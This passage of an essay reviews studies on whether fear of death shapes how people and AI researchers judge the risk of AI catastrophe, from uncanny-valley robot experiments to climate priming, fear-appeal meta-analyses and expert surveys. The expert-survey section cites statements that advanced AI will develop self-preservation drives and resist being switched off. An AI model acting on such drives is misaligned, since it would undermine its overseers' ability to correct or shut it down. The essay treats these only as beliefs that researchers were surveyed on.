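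He recruited 63 people from an online gaming site. About half saw a picture of an android's head and upper body, switched off and detached from the rest of its body, with its eyes turned upwards. The others saw a picture of a young woman. Everyone then looked at pictures of everyday objects and answered eight questions about what they had seen, which served as the delay.

Next, participants read speeches by a charismatic politician and by one who emphasised relationships. They then read comments from two foreign students, one praising the participant's country and one criticising it. Earlier experiments had suggested that reminders of death make charismatic leaders and patriotic comments more appealing. Participants rated how likeable and insightful each person was on nine-point scales. The table shows the average of the two ratings.

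| Person rated | Saw the android | Saw the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Charismatic politician | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Relationship-oriented politician | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Student who praised the country | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| Student who criticised the country | 4.7 | 5.3 |

All four differences were in the direction MacDorman predicted. Subtracting the critic's rating from the praising student's, as researchers did in Many Labs 4, gives a worldview defence score of about 1.7 for people who saw the android and 0.9 for the others. About 71% of those who saw the android would have voted for the student who praised their country, compared with half of the others.

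But 63 people are too few for much confidence. If the pictures made no difference, a gap as large as 21 percentage points would still arise about 9% of the time. The choice of pictures is also a problem, because the android looked like a corpse and the woman was alive. Photographs of a dead body and a cheerful, working android would help show whether people were reacting to the machine or to signs of death.

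MacDorman also gave participants word puzzles, some with death-related solutions. According to Koschate, Potter and colleagues' *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley*, he found no direct effect of the pictures on their answers. They suggest that he measured death thoughts too late. That is possible, but then it is hard to explain why the worldview ratings changed, since they also came after the delay.

Koschate and her colleagues tried again with an immediate measure. They showed 95 people a photograph of one of three robots for 30 seconds, then asked them to complete word fragments, six of which could be completed as words about death. People who saw Jules, a realistic head with artificial skin and hair, gave 3.97 death-related words on average. Those who saw ASIMO, which has a blank visor for a face, gave 1.94, and those who saw Pepper, which looks like a cartoon character, gave 1.00. The robots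 differed in much more than how human they looked, and the number of death-related words did not simply rise with human likeness, since ASIMO, the least human of the three, prompted more than Pepper.

The differences are also implausibly large. Jules and Pepper were 4.2 standard deviations apart. In the 22 laboratories that tested Trafimow and Hughes's result with the same kind of task, students who had just written about their own deaths completed at most an average of 3.00 out of six words as death-related, and in most laboratories the average was about two or fewer. It seems very unlikely that looking at a photograph of a robot for half a minute reminds people of death much more strongly than writing about their own.

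In their main experiment, 44 people each told Jules a story about a success and another about a failure. For half of them, the robot head smiled at the success and looked sad at the failure, and for the rest it only blinked. People who saw the expressions found the robot less uncanny and had fewer death thoughts. Koschate and colleagues concluded that having fewer death thoughts explained why people found it less uncanny. But the experiment varied the robot's expressions, not the death thoughts, so it can't establish that the death thoughts changed first. People might have had fewer death thoughts because the robot seemed less uncanny.

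### Carers, surgeons and coffee machines

Some robots don't look human, and most AI systems have no face. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Effects of Caregiving Robots on Mortality Salience with the Elderly*, Gruber (2020) expected that a robot might weaken the protection that close relationships give against fear of death. She showed elderly people living in institutions a video of either a caregiving robot that did not look human or a human caregiver. She found no significant difference between the two groups in thoughts of death or anxiety about it.

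This does not contradict MacDorman, since her robot was not humanlike. It is some evidence that being a machine is not enough to bring death to mind. However, both videos showed someone being looked after, which may itself have reminded residents of age and decline, so the comparison could have missed an effect.

Other researchers reversed the order by reminding people of death and then asking what they thought of a machine. *Going under Dr. Robot's knife* (2024) reports an experiment in which 196 people judged an autonomous robot surgeon. Without a reminder of death, people trusted a more humanlike robot more and were more willing to let it operate on them. The reminder raised trust in the less humanlike robot to about the same level, but did not raise trust in the more humanlike one.

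This is the most interesting of the machine experiments for AI because participants judged whether to trust an autonomous system with their lives. Thinking about death made them more willing to do so. This fits the idea that some people will welcome AI because it might prevent or delay death. A simpler explanation is that people who have just thought about dying want surgery that might keep them alive and care less about who or what performs it. We can't infer from either explanation how they would judge a machine that might kill them.

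*Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations* (2024) reports a similar experiment with coffee machines. At Ningbo University in China, 160 participants wrote about dying or having a tooth removed, then used a seven-point scale to rate a machine with or without humanlike features. Writing about death raised the average rating of the humanlike machine from 3.4 to 5.4 and lowered that of the plain one from 3.9 to 2.8. The proposed explanation is that products with human features provide comfort and a sense of company.

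With 40 people per group, we can recover the effect size for the humanlike machine from the reported t of 17.955:

d = t × √(2 / n) = 17.955 × √(2 / 40) ≈ 4.0

That is more than five times the average in Burke's meta-analysis, which was already too high. If ratings followed a bell curve, the typical person who had thought about death would like the machine more than practically everyone who had thought about a tooth. People's opinions of coffee machines usually vary more than that. I would not use the result as evidence about AI, or even about coffee machines, until someone repeats the experiment.

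Taken at face value, the machine experiments suggest that humanlike robots can remind people of death and that people thinking about death like machines more. If both are true, reminding people of death should make an android more appealing, but in the uncanny valley, robots that look almost human are less appealing. Small samples and large differences between the machines are a more likely explanation for these results than anything special about death and technology.

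### Climate change as a substitute for AI

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people were reminded of death and then judged an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The closest comparison is climate change, another global danger that some people regard as exaggerated. For *The impact of death priming on climate change denial* (2024), Gerber, Anaki and colleagues recruited 219 American Democrats and Republicans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Some participants answered true-or-false questions about their fear of death, and others about their fear of pain. They then rated statements such as "Warming of the Earth's climate is natural and does not depend on human influence", either immediately or after a five-minute word puzzle.

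The researchers preregistered the study. They predicted that a reminder of death would at first reduce denial in everyone, but after the delay would increase it among Republicans, because climate policy may threaten their beliefs about free markets and personal freedom.

The results matched the first prediction. Among people who answered immediately, denial averaged 3.37 on the six-point scale after the questions about death and 3.69 after those about pain (d ≈ 0.4, p = .033).

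This is the opposite of the denial that proximal defences seemed to predict for AI. The theory allows both, because people can respond to a conscious thought of death by telling themselves the danger is exaggerated or by acting to reduce it. Gerber and colleagues cite a study in which people were more inclined to use sun lotion right after a reminder of death, and less inclined after a delay. They also argue that people avoid looking at abstract threats but pay close attention to immediate ones.

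This leaves it unclear how a reminder of death should affect an estimate of AI risk in the first few minutes. Anyone can buy sun lotion, but few people can do much about AI. If people acknowledge a danger only when they can act on it, warnings that offer no course of action should produce more denial. If they acknowledge it whenever it seems close, the expected date of the catastrophe should matter more. Researchers would have to vary the available action and the expected date separately before they could count either denial or acknowledgment as support for the theory.

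The evidence for the second prediction is much weaker. After the delay, Republicans reminded of death scored about 4.0 on denial, compared with 3.4 in the other group, but the two groups together had only 49 Republicans. The theory predicts that the pattern will differ between the parties, but the test for this difference was far from significant (p = .36). In a separate analysis of Republicans alone, the expected combined effect of reminder and delay became significant only after the researchers adjusted for how politically active people were.

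Participants reported their political activity at the end of the session, so the reminder of death could have changed their answers. Adjusting for something the experiment may have affected can create a difference or hide one. Gerber and colleagues mention this problem and say that the result justifies only a larger study.

By contrast, in a conference poster, *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, King and Williamson (2024) found that reminders of death and reminders of climate change both made attitudes less favourable to the environment and increased hostility to outsiders among 273 people of college age. This is hard to reconcile with the immediate fall in denial, though someone can accept that climate change is real and still not want to make sacrifices for the environment.

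The poster matters for AI mainly because reminders of climate change seem to have acted like reminders of death. If so, a warning about a global danger could affect readers' judgement without any separate writing task. But the climate reminders contained information about climate, or at least brought it to mind, and people may have disliked being lectured. Hostility to outsiders is harder to explain that way, and it is the opposite of the reduced worldview defence that followed the apocalyptic video.

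These climate experiments can show whether thoughts of death change how people judge a global danger when the evidence stays the same, but not which way such thoughts would push judgements about AI. American views on climate change depend heavily on party, so researchers can guess in advance who will feel threatened. With AI, they would first have to find out which beliefs a warning threatens, and supporters of the same party may hold quite different beliefs.

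The evidence about robots is even less direct, since a fear of eerie faces might have nothing to do with a fear of software that pursues the wrong goals. The apocalyptic video at least dealt with extinction, but participants did not have to judge whether an argument was sound. Nobody appears to have run even the basic test of whether people complete COFF\_\_ as "coffin" more often after reading that AI could kill them than after reading that it could take their job.

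## What does predict how the public judges AI catastrophe?

Most researchers who study public opinion on AI risk have asked people about their personality, fears and beliefs about the future, or shown them alarming headlines and measured what changed, without reminding them of death. Several of these factors predict how worried people are about AI, and all of the results can be explained without a fear of death.

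### How worried people are

*P(doom) versus AI optimism* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a June 2023 survey of 402 American adults, most of whom disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". (P(doom) is an informal term for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Opinion seems to have soured since. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) cites newer surveys in which many Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and more thought it harmful than beneficial. But those surveys were about AI in general, and someone can think it harmful because of lost jobs or privacy without expecting it to kill anyone.

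In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely humanity is to die out this century from any cause. The median estimate was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, but the difference was not statistically significant. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the averages to 20% and 23%. The American estimates had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points, and an effect of d = 0.17 from reminders of death would account for less than 1% of that variation.

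People's estimates are also a poor guide to what they want done. In the same American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind law and order. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Some participants first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the median probability at which they would give human extinction the same priority from 20% to 9.5%. But their preferences hardly changed when they had to choose between preventing extinction and addressing problems such as healthcare or homelessness (d = 0.07).

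UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a similar result about automation. Among 2,440 American adults, reading that advanced AI might arrive sooner slightly increased anxiety about losing jobs but had no meaningful effect on support for retraining or a universal basic income. Campaigners who see public inaction as denial may be mistaken, because people can accept that a danger is real and still care more about something else.

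Basic facts about a person don't help much to predict their view. In *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025), 664 students estimated their own p(doom), and their answers split sharply between low and high. The estimates were not significantly related to gender, group of departments or type of degree, but socioeconomic status differed between the low and high groups.

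### Faith in science

A person's general view of science is more informative. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of attitudes to AI across many countries, found that the belief that science and technology bring benefits was the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI. Leaving this question out of the statistical model lowered its AUC, a measure of accuracy, by about 0.02. This means that, given pairs of people in which only one views AI favourably, the model would pick the wrong person in about two more pairs per hundred. The loss is small, but removing other questions reduced accuracy less.

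The result fits both the terror management account of faith in progress and the simpler idea that people rely on technology's past record. *Conditional Values* also found that the relationship was stronger in some countries than in others. People can see AI as different from earlier technologies because it acts autonomously and is hard to understand.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

For *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 American adults in mid-2025, after six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in the United States and Canada. For the survey, they recruited Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. In this sample, 28.9% agreed that the world would end in their lifetime.

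Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether people thought the world would end soon. Billet and colleagues suspected that two people who expect this might respond very differently if one blames humans and the other believes it is part of a divine plan. Their 25-question scale therefore measures five facets of the belief.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to consider one of five categories of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. The three actions offered were spending 10% of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order (quoted in Felton 2026, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*).

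| Facet | What it measures | How people with higher scores responded to global risks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw them as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Saw them as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or supernatural forces will cause it | Gave less support to extreme action |
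| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will ultimately be good | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

End-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). That is a lot for a questionnaire about beliefs, although most of the variation remains unexplained. These beliefs consistently ranked near the top of the predictors measured, which also included political orientation, cultural worldviews, personal experience of the risk and what people in the participant's community thought of it. Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) reports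 that they still predicted responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and conservatism, and general conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism did not explain the patterns either.

These results combine all five categories of risk, so they can't show how end-of-world beliefs affect judgements about AI in particular. Only about 280 people would have considered technological risks, and that category included disinformation as well as AI. With so few people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.12 either way, so it would be hard to tell whether AI differed from nuclear war or debt crises unless the difference was large.

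The predictor also overlaps with what it predicts. Suppose a programmer reads the case for AI catastrophe, looks for flaws and ends up convinced. On Billet and colleagues' scale, this person would register as believing that the end is near and that humans will cause it. They would also rate technological risk as severe and might well support drastic action. Someone whose lifelong expectation of doom had coloured their view of AI would give the same answers. The study was observational apart from the assignment to a category, so it cannot distinguish between the two.

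Billet and colleagues compared their scale with anxiety about death, and StudyFinds reports that the two were psychologically distinct. This counts against treating belief that the world is ending as just another expression of the fear of dying. The two could still be related, though, and fear of death could make some of these beliefs more attractive.

Billet offered a similar explanation for people who welcome the end. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), he said that people who think their actions matter in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. This sounds like terror management theory, since such people have a part to play and expect something to survive the catastrophe. But it does not explain why the same people also gave more support to extreme measures, a result that puzzled the researchers. If the belief comforts people about the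 end of the world, they should have less reason to want martial law to prevent it.

Nonreligious participants scored low on divine causality, did not see the end of the world as a good thing, and thought it was further off than religious participants did. Participants of every religious background tended to agree that humans would play a part in the fate of the species. Belief in human causation is therefore a better model for secular people who worry about AI than religious prophecy is.

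### Headlines about catastrophe

Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing what people read. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with a total of 10,800 participants. They tested the common criticism that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

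Hoes and Gilardi ran three studies in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, except for a control group that read nothing. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's described immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's emphasised AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

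The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read the existential headlines than in the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about three of the 69 preregistered hypotheses would reach the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

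| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

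The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase of 0.28 is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up a point on the five-point scale. People did not become consistently less concerned about immediate harms. The strongest evidence of a drop is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction, but the difference in the larger Study 3 was small and in the opposite direction. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

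These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people respond to a frightening message about AI by denying the danger. Participants gave their ratings in the same session, presumably while they were still thinking about the headlines. According to terror management theory, proximal defences should be active then, so ratings of existential risk should have fallen. Some denial could still have occurred, because the headlines gave participants reasons for concern as well as frightening them. If the information alone would have raised the average rating by 0.40 and denial lowered it by 0.12, the result would be the same increase of 0.28.

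The result has other limitations. The capability question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this wording could mix up likelihood with impact, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a higher p(doom). Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected of them, and five headlines are a much weaker reminder of death than a book about extinction.

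The experiment also did not measure how carefully people were thinking. People who keep worrying about bias and job losses have not narrowed their attention to extinction, but they might still be worse at spotting a bad argument about it. A researcher could test this by giving frightened and calm readers strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion. If fear shuts down thought, the frightened readers should be worse at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones.

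*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a separate point about the criticism that Hoes and Gilardi set out to test. Individual readers may have room for both concerns, but governments and funders do not, because their money and staff are limited.

### Does fear backfire?

Most of the evidence about frightening messages comes from subjects other than AI, mainly health. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. In each study, some people saw a message meant to frighten them into doing something, such as going for a cancer test, and a comparison group did not. The messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of d = 0.29, so the typical person who saw one was more persuaded than 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances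 in which such messages backfired.

In the meta-analysis, messages were more effective when they presented the danger as severe and likely to affect the reader, and when they told people they could do something about it. Without that assurance, the effect was weaker but did not reverse. The results didn't support an old theory that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones because people stop listening or find fault with them.

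The third condition is a problem for warnings about AI. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, how much different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. Governments averaged 5.8 and typical citizens 3.0. A warning that gives readers nothing useful to do should therefore have less effect than an advertisement for cancer screening, and campaigners could mistake the weak response for denial.

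Of the 248 studies, 89 used messages that explicitly mentioned death, which allowed Tannenbaum and colleagues to test three predictions from terror management theory:

- If a message recommends something that raises self-esteem, such as dieting to improve one's looks, mentioning death should make it more effective.
- If it asks people to give up something that raises their self-esteem, mentioning death should make it less effective.
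- Mentioning death should help more when researchers measure the outcome after a delay.

None of these predictions held up. The second is especially relevant to AI, because engineers who heed a warning that AI could kill everyone would have to doubt, or even stop, work they are proud of. According to the theory, mentioning death should make them resist the warning. But the meta-analysis compared different studies rather than randomly adding mentions of death to otherwise identical messages, so other differences between the studies could have hidden an effect.

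*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who dispute the general conclusion, arguing that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Publication bias could also have inflated the average effect, since only 9% of the articles in the meta-analysis were unpublished and the missing studies might include some that backfired. Changes in attitude do not always lead to action, either. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and information seeking. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference.

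Even when the messages persuaded people, the experiments don't show that fear was the reason. Researchers measured fear in only 71 of Tannenbaum's 248 studies. A message that emphasises the danger of cancer also informs people about it, and they may book a test because of what they learned.

### Anxiety and pessimism about AI

Surveys that measure emotion directly find that it is related to people's views of AI. In Guingrich and Graziano's sample, people who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI's large-scale impact less favourably, while those who were more agreeable or more comfortable with technology viewed it more favourably. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that self-esteem, which the researchers counted as part of social health, also went with a more positive view.

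People who are lonely, anxious and unsure of themselves tend to expect the worst in general, which could explain this last result. Supporters of terror management theory might still claim it as evidence, because self-esteem has a role in the theory. But the result would need an explanation specific to AI or death only if these people were more pessimistic about AI than about the economy or their own health.

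*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins improving itself. The table shows how strongly two emotional measures correlated with their other answers.

| | Expects good consequences | Expects bad consequences | Favourable attitude to AI |
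|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of the singularity | −0.28 | 0.51 | −0.30 |
| Positive feelings about the singularity | 0.62 | −0.56 | 0.57 |

Among 159 people, the correlation between fear and expecting bad consequences had a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.62, so the relationship is fairly strong even at the low end. Political orientation was not significantly related to people's feelings, expectations or attitudes.

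Fear of AI may also consist of several distinct fears. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024 with 63 questions, which fell into nine groups. One group of three questions measured fear that AI systems will act on their own or dominate people. Others covered job losses, discomfort with using AI, and "technoparanoia", meaning anxiety about surveillance, control and misuse. The strongest predictors of general anxiety about AI were technoparanoia and a sense that society is overlooking AI's risks. People who felt competent with technology were less anxious, and age made no significant difference.

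In this survey, people who used AI were somewhat more anxious than people who did not (d = 0.17 to 0.29 on general anxiety and two related measures). In Coelho's sample, heavier users had more favourable attitudes toward AI (a correlation of 0.23). Perhaps using AI makes people both like it more and see more to worry about, or the two samples just differed. Either way, psychologists can't assume that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it.

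### Which comes first, the fear or the forecast?

A correlation of 0.51 between fear and bad expectations could arise because fear makes people expect worse consequences, or because people who expect terrible consequences are reasonably afraid of them.

A third factor, such as neuroticism, could also cause both. A single trait would have to correlate with each measure at about √0.51 ≈ 0.71 to produce the whole correlation of 0.51. Personality traits rarely predict opinions that well, so one trait is unlikely to explain all of it, although several together might explain much of it.

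The wording of the questions probably contributes as well. Coelho and colleagues measured fear by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I am concerned that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable". Someone who thinks this is likely would presumably agree even if they felt calm. Because the answers reflect beliefs about AI as well as feelings, they are bound to correlate with other beliefs about AI.

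Coelho and colleagues then fitted a model in which feelings and fear influence expected consequences, which in turn influence attitudes to AI. They assumed those directions of influence, and a model with some of them reversed could fit the same data. Oddly, fear on its own went with less favourable attitudes (−0.30), but its total effect in the model was to make attitudes more favourable (0.32). The sign probably changed because fear and negative feelings overlap so much that 159 people were not enough to separate their effects.

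To show that fear changes people's forecasts, an experimenter has to change their fear while keeping the evidence the same. Death reminders could do that, but headlines about AI catastrophe change both the fear and the evidence.

Surveys about AI seldom measure death anxiety. Guingrich and Graziano measured loneliness and self-esteem, Coelho and colleagues measured fear of the singularity, and Uğur and Dursun measured nine kinds of reaction to AI, but none of them measured fear of dying. A standard death anxiety questionnaire would add a few minutes to a survey. It would not settle whether fear of death causes alarm about AI or the reverse, but if death anxiety were unrelated to p(doom), the claim that fear of death drives the alarm would be hard to defend without another way to measure that fear.

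### Judging risk by feeling

If emotion does affect how people judge AI, it need not come from the thought of death. Psychologists have a simpler theory, the affect heuristic, which says that people often judge how dangerous something is by how it makes them feel. Coelho and colleagues cite research by Paul Slovic and Robert Zajonc, who argued that emotional reactions are quick and automatic and shape the evaluation that follows. On this theory, someone who gets a bad feeling from the words "superintelligent AI" will tend to think its risks are high and its benefits low, without weighing the two separately.

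The affect heuristic predicts that people who expect more good consequences from AI will expect fewer bad ones. Coelho's sample showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.38. There is no obvious reason for it in the technology itself, because an AI powerful enough to cure most diseases might also be powerful enough to kill everyone. But the correlation would also appear if some people had thought about whether AI can be controlled and based both answers on their conclusion.

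The theory predicts that a frightening message should immediately raise most people's estimates of the risk, and that the bad feeling may spread to AI risks the message did not mention. Unlike terror management theory, it does not involve denial, a delay or a worldview to defend. Hoes and Gilardi's existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18. The increase in the third study was smaller and not significant after the correction.

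This is modest support, because the headlines could also have persuaded people that AI is more powerful than they thought, and a more powerful AI can do more harm of every kind. The headlines about benefits allow a better test. They also suggest that AI is powerful, but they should create a good feeling, so they should lower ratings of risk if the affect heuristic is the explanation and raise them if perceived power is. Anyone can run this test, because Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public.

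### Losing control

Another explanation draws on compensatory control theory, because warnings about AI are often about losing control. According to the theory, people need to feel that the world is orderly and predictable. When they feel less control over their own lives, they look for order elsewhere, such as in a strong government or a strict hierarchy.

Justin Friesen tested part of this idea at the University of Waterloo in several experiments that did not involve machines. When he threatened people's sense of personal control, they saw more hierarchy in ambiguous social situations and liked it more in business. The effect reversed when he described a hierarchy as unstructured, which suggests that people were attracted to hierarchy because it offered order.

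*Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to robots in three experiments with 1,128 Chinese participants. In the first, 270 people read either an article about robots replacing human workers or one that dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read about robots replacing workers felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred hierarchy more strongly.

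The second experiment, with 400 people, tested whether loss of control was responsible. After reading one of the same articles, half of the participants wrote about a time when they had been in control, and the others wrote about an everyday routine. The alarming article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed people's sense of control directly.

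In the third study, 458 people watched videos of robots either succeeding or struggling at tasks such as opening doors and moving boxes. They then read that society was either well prepared or unprepared to regulate AI. Watching capable robots increased the preference for hierarchy only among people who had read that society was unprepared.

Feng Yu, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Dolan (2026), *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, that participants may not have distinguished robots from AI and that all of them came from China, where people are relatively accepting of hierarchy. The comparison articles and videos made robots look unimpressive, so some of the difference could come from reassurance rather than threat. The experiments measured what people wanted from society, not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Loss of control might explain why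 someone worried about AI supports drastic government action, but not why they became worried.

These results still make it hard to treat worldview defence as evidence of a fear of death. In *Perceived robot threats reduce pro-social tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025) report eight related studies in which people who felt threatened by robots were less inclined to help others, mainly outsiders. They attribute this to collective anxiety. Harshness towards outsiders is also one of the reactions that terror management researchers look for after reminding people of death, but the threat in these studies came from machines that might take people's jobs.

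Even if an experiment found that warnings about AI catastrophe made people more hostile to foreigners or more attached to their leaders, it would therefore not show that the warnings worked by reminding people of death. If loss of control causes the effect, it should disappear when people write about a time they were in control. If fear of death causes it, a warning about AI that leaves people just as powerless but in no danger of dying should have little or no such effect.

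## What explains disagreement among AI researchers?

No one appears to have measured death anxiety or worldview defence in AI researchers, or in the forecasters who estimate AI risk. Valentine's claim that fear drives alarm in the AI safety community rests mostly on his own experience. The closest study, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), used a questionnaire to measure existential anxiety in the general public in Saudi Arabia. Other studies have measured what experts know about AI risk, which beliefs go together, and how much their forecasts change when they argue with people who disagree.

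### How far apart they are

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers it effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). Most researchers' estimates fall in between, but they depend heavily on how the question is asked.

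In its third survey of researchers about the future of AI, the group AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat.

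*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked 4,260 researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, without asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. But the question measures only which worry researchers rank first. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a near-certainty of mass misinformation might well name misinformation, so the two surveys are compatible.

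The format of a probability question can affect answers more than psychologists have ever claimed reminders of death do. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in ...") than in percentages. An employee of the institute said the size of the difference had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts, because most of them had already formed a view, but nobody had checked.

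### AI as a tool or as an agent

Field wanted to know which beliefs underlie researchers' estimates of AI risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements drawn from common objections to AI safety, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that someone could always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table shows average agreement with some of the statements, from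 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
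| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably seven, since each of their nine averages is a multiple of one-seventh.

Field also asked how well participants knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the term for a central step in the argument for AI catastrophe: staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. Yet only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.)

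Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much of the scepticism may come from not having read the arguments.

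Field's explanation is more mundane than fear of death, but the survey doesn't establish it. People who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety than people who think the subject is silly. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, where they would have met both the terms and other people who were worried. The correlation of −0.23 also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Responses to the statement about self-preservation complicate Field's explanation further. Overall, 51% of the experts agreed with it, and agreement among academics and industry staff was not far below that among safety researchers. Many people who didn't know the term "instrumental convergence" already accepted something close to the idea.

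Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about powerful technology, including a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. If experts deny danger while death is on their minds, the three warnings should have made them more dismissive. Answers instead shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift wasn't statistically significant. Only 87 people took part in this stage, about 22 per passage, and they had rated the same statements minutes earlier, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

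### Four months of argument

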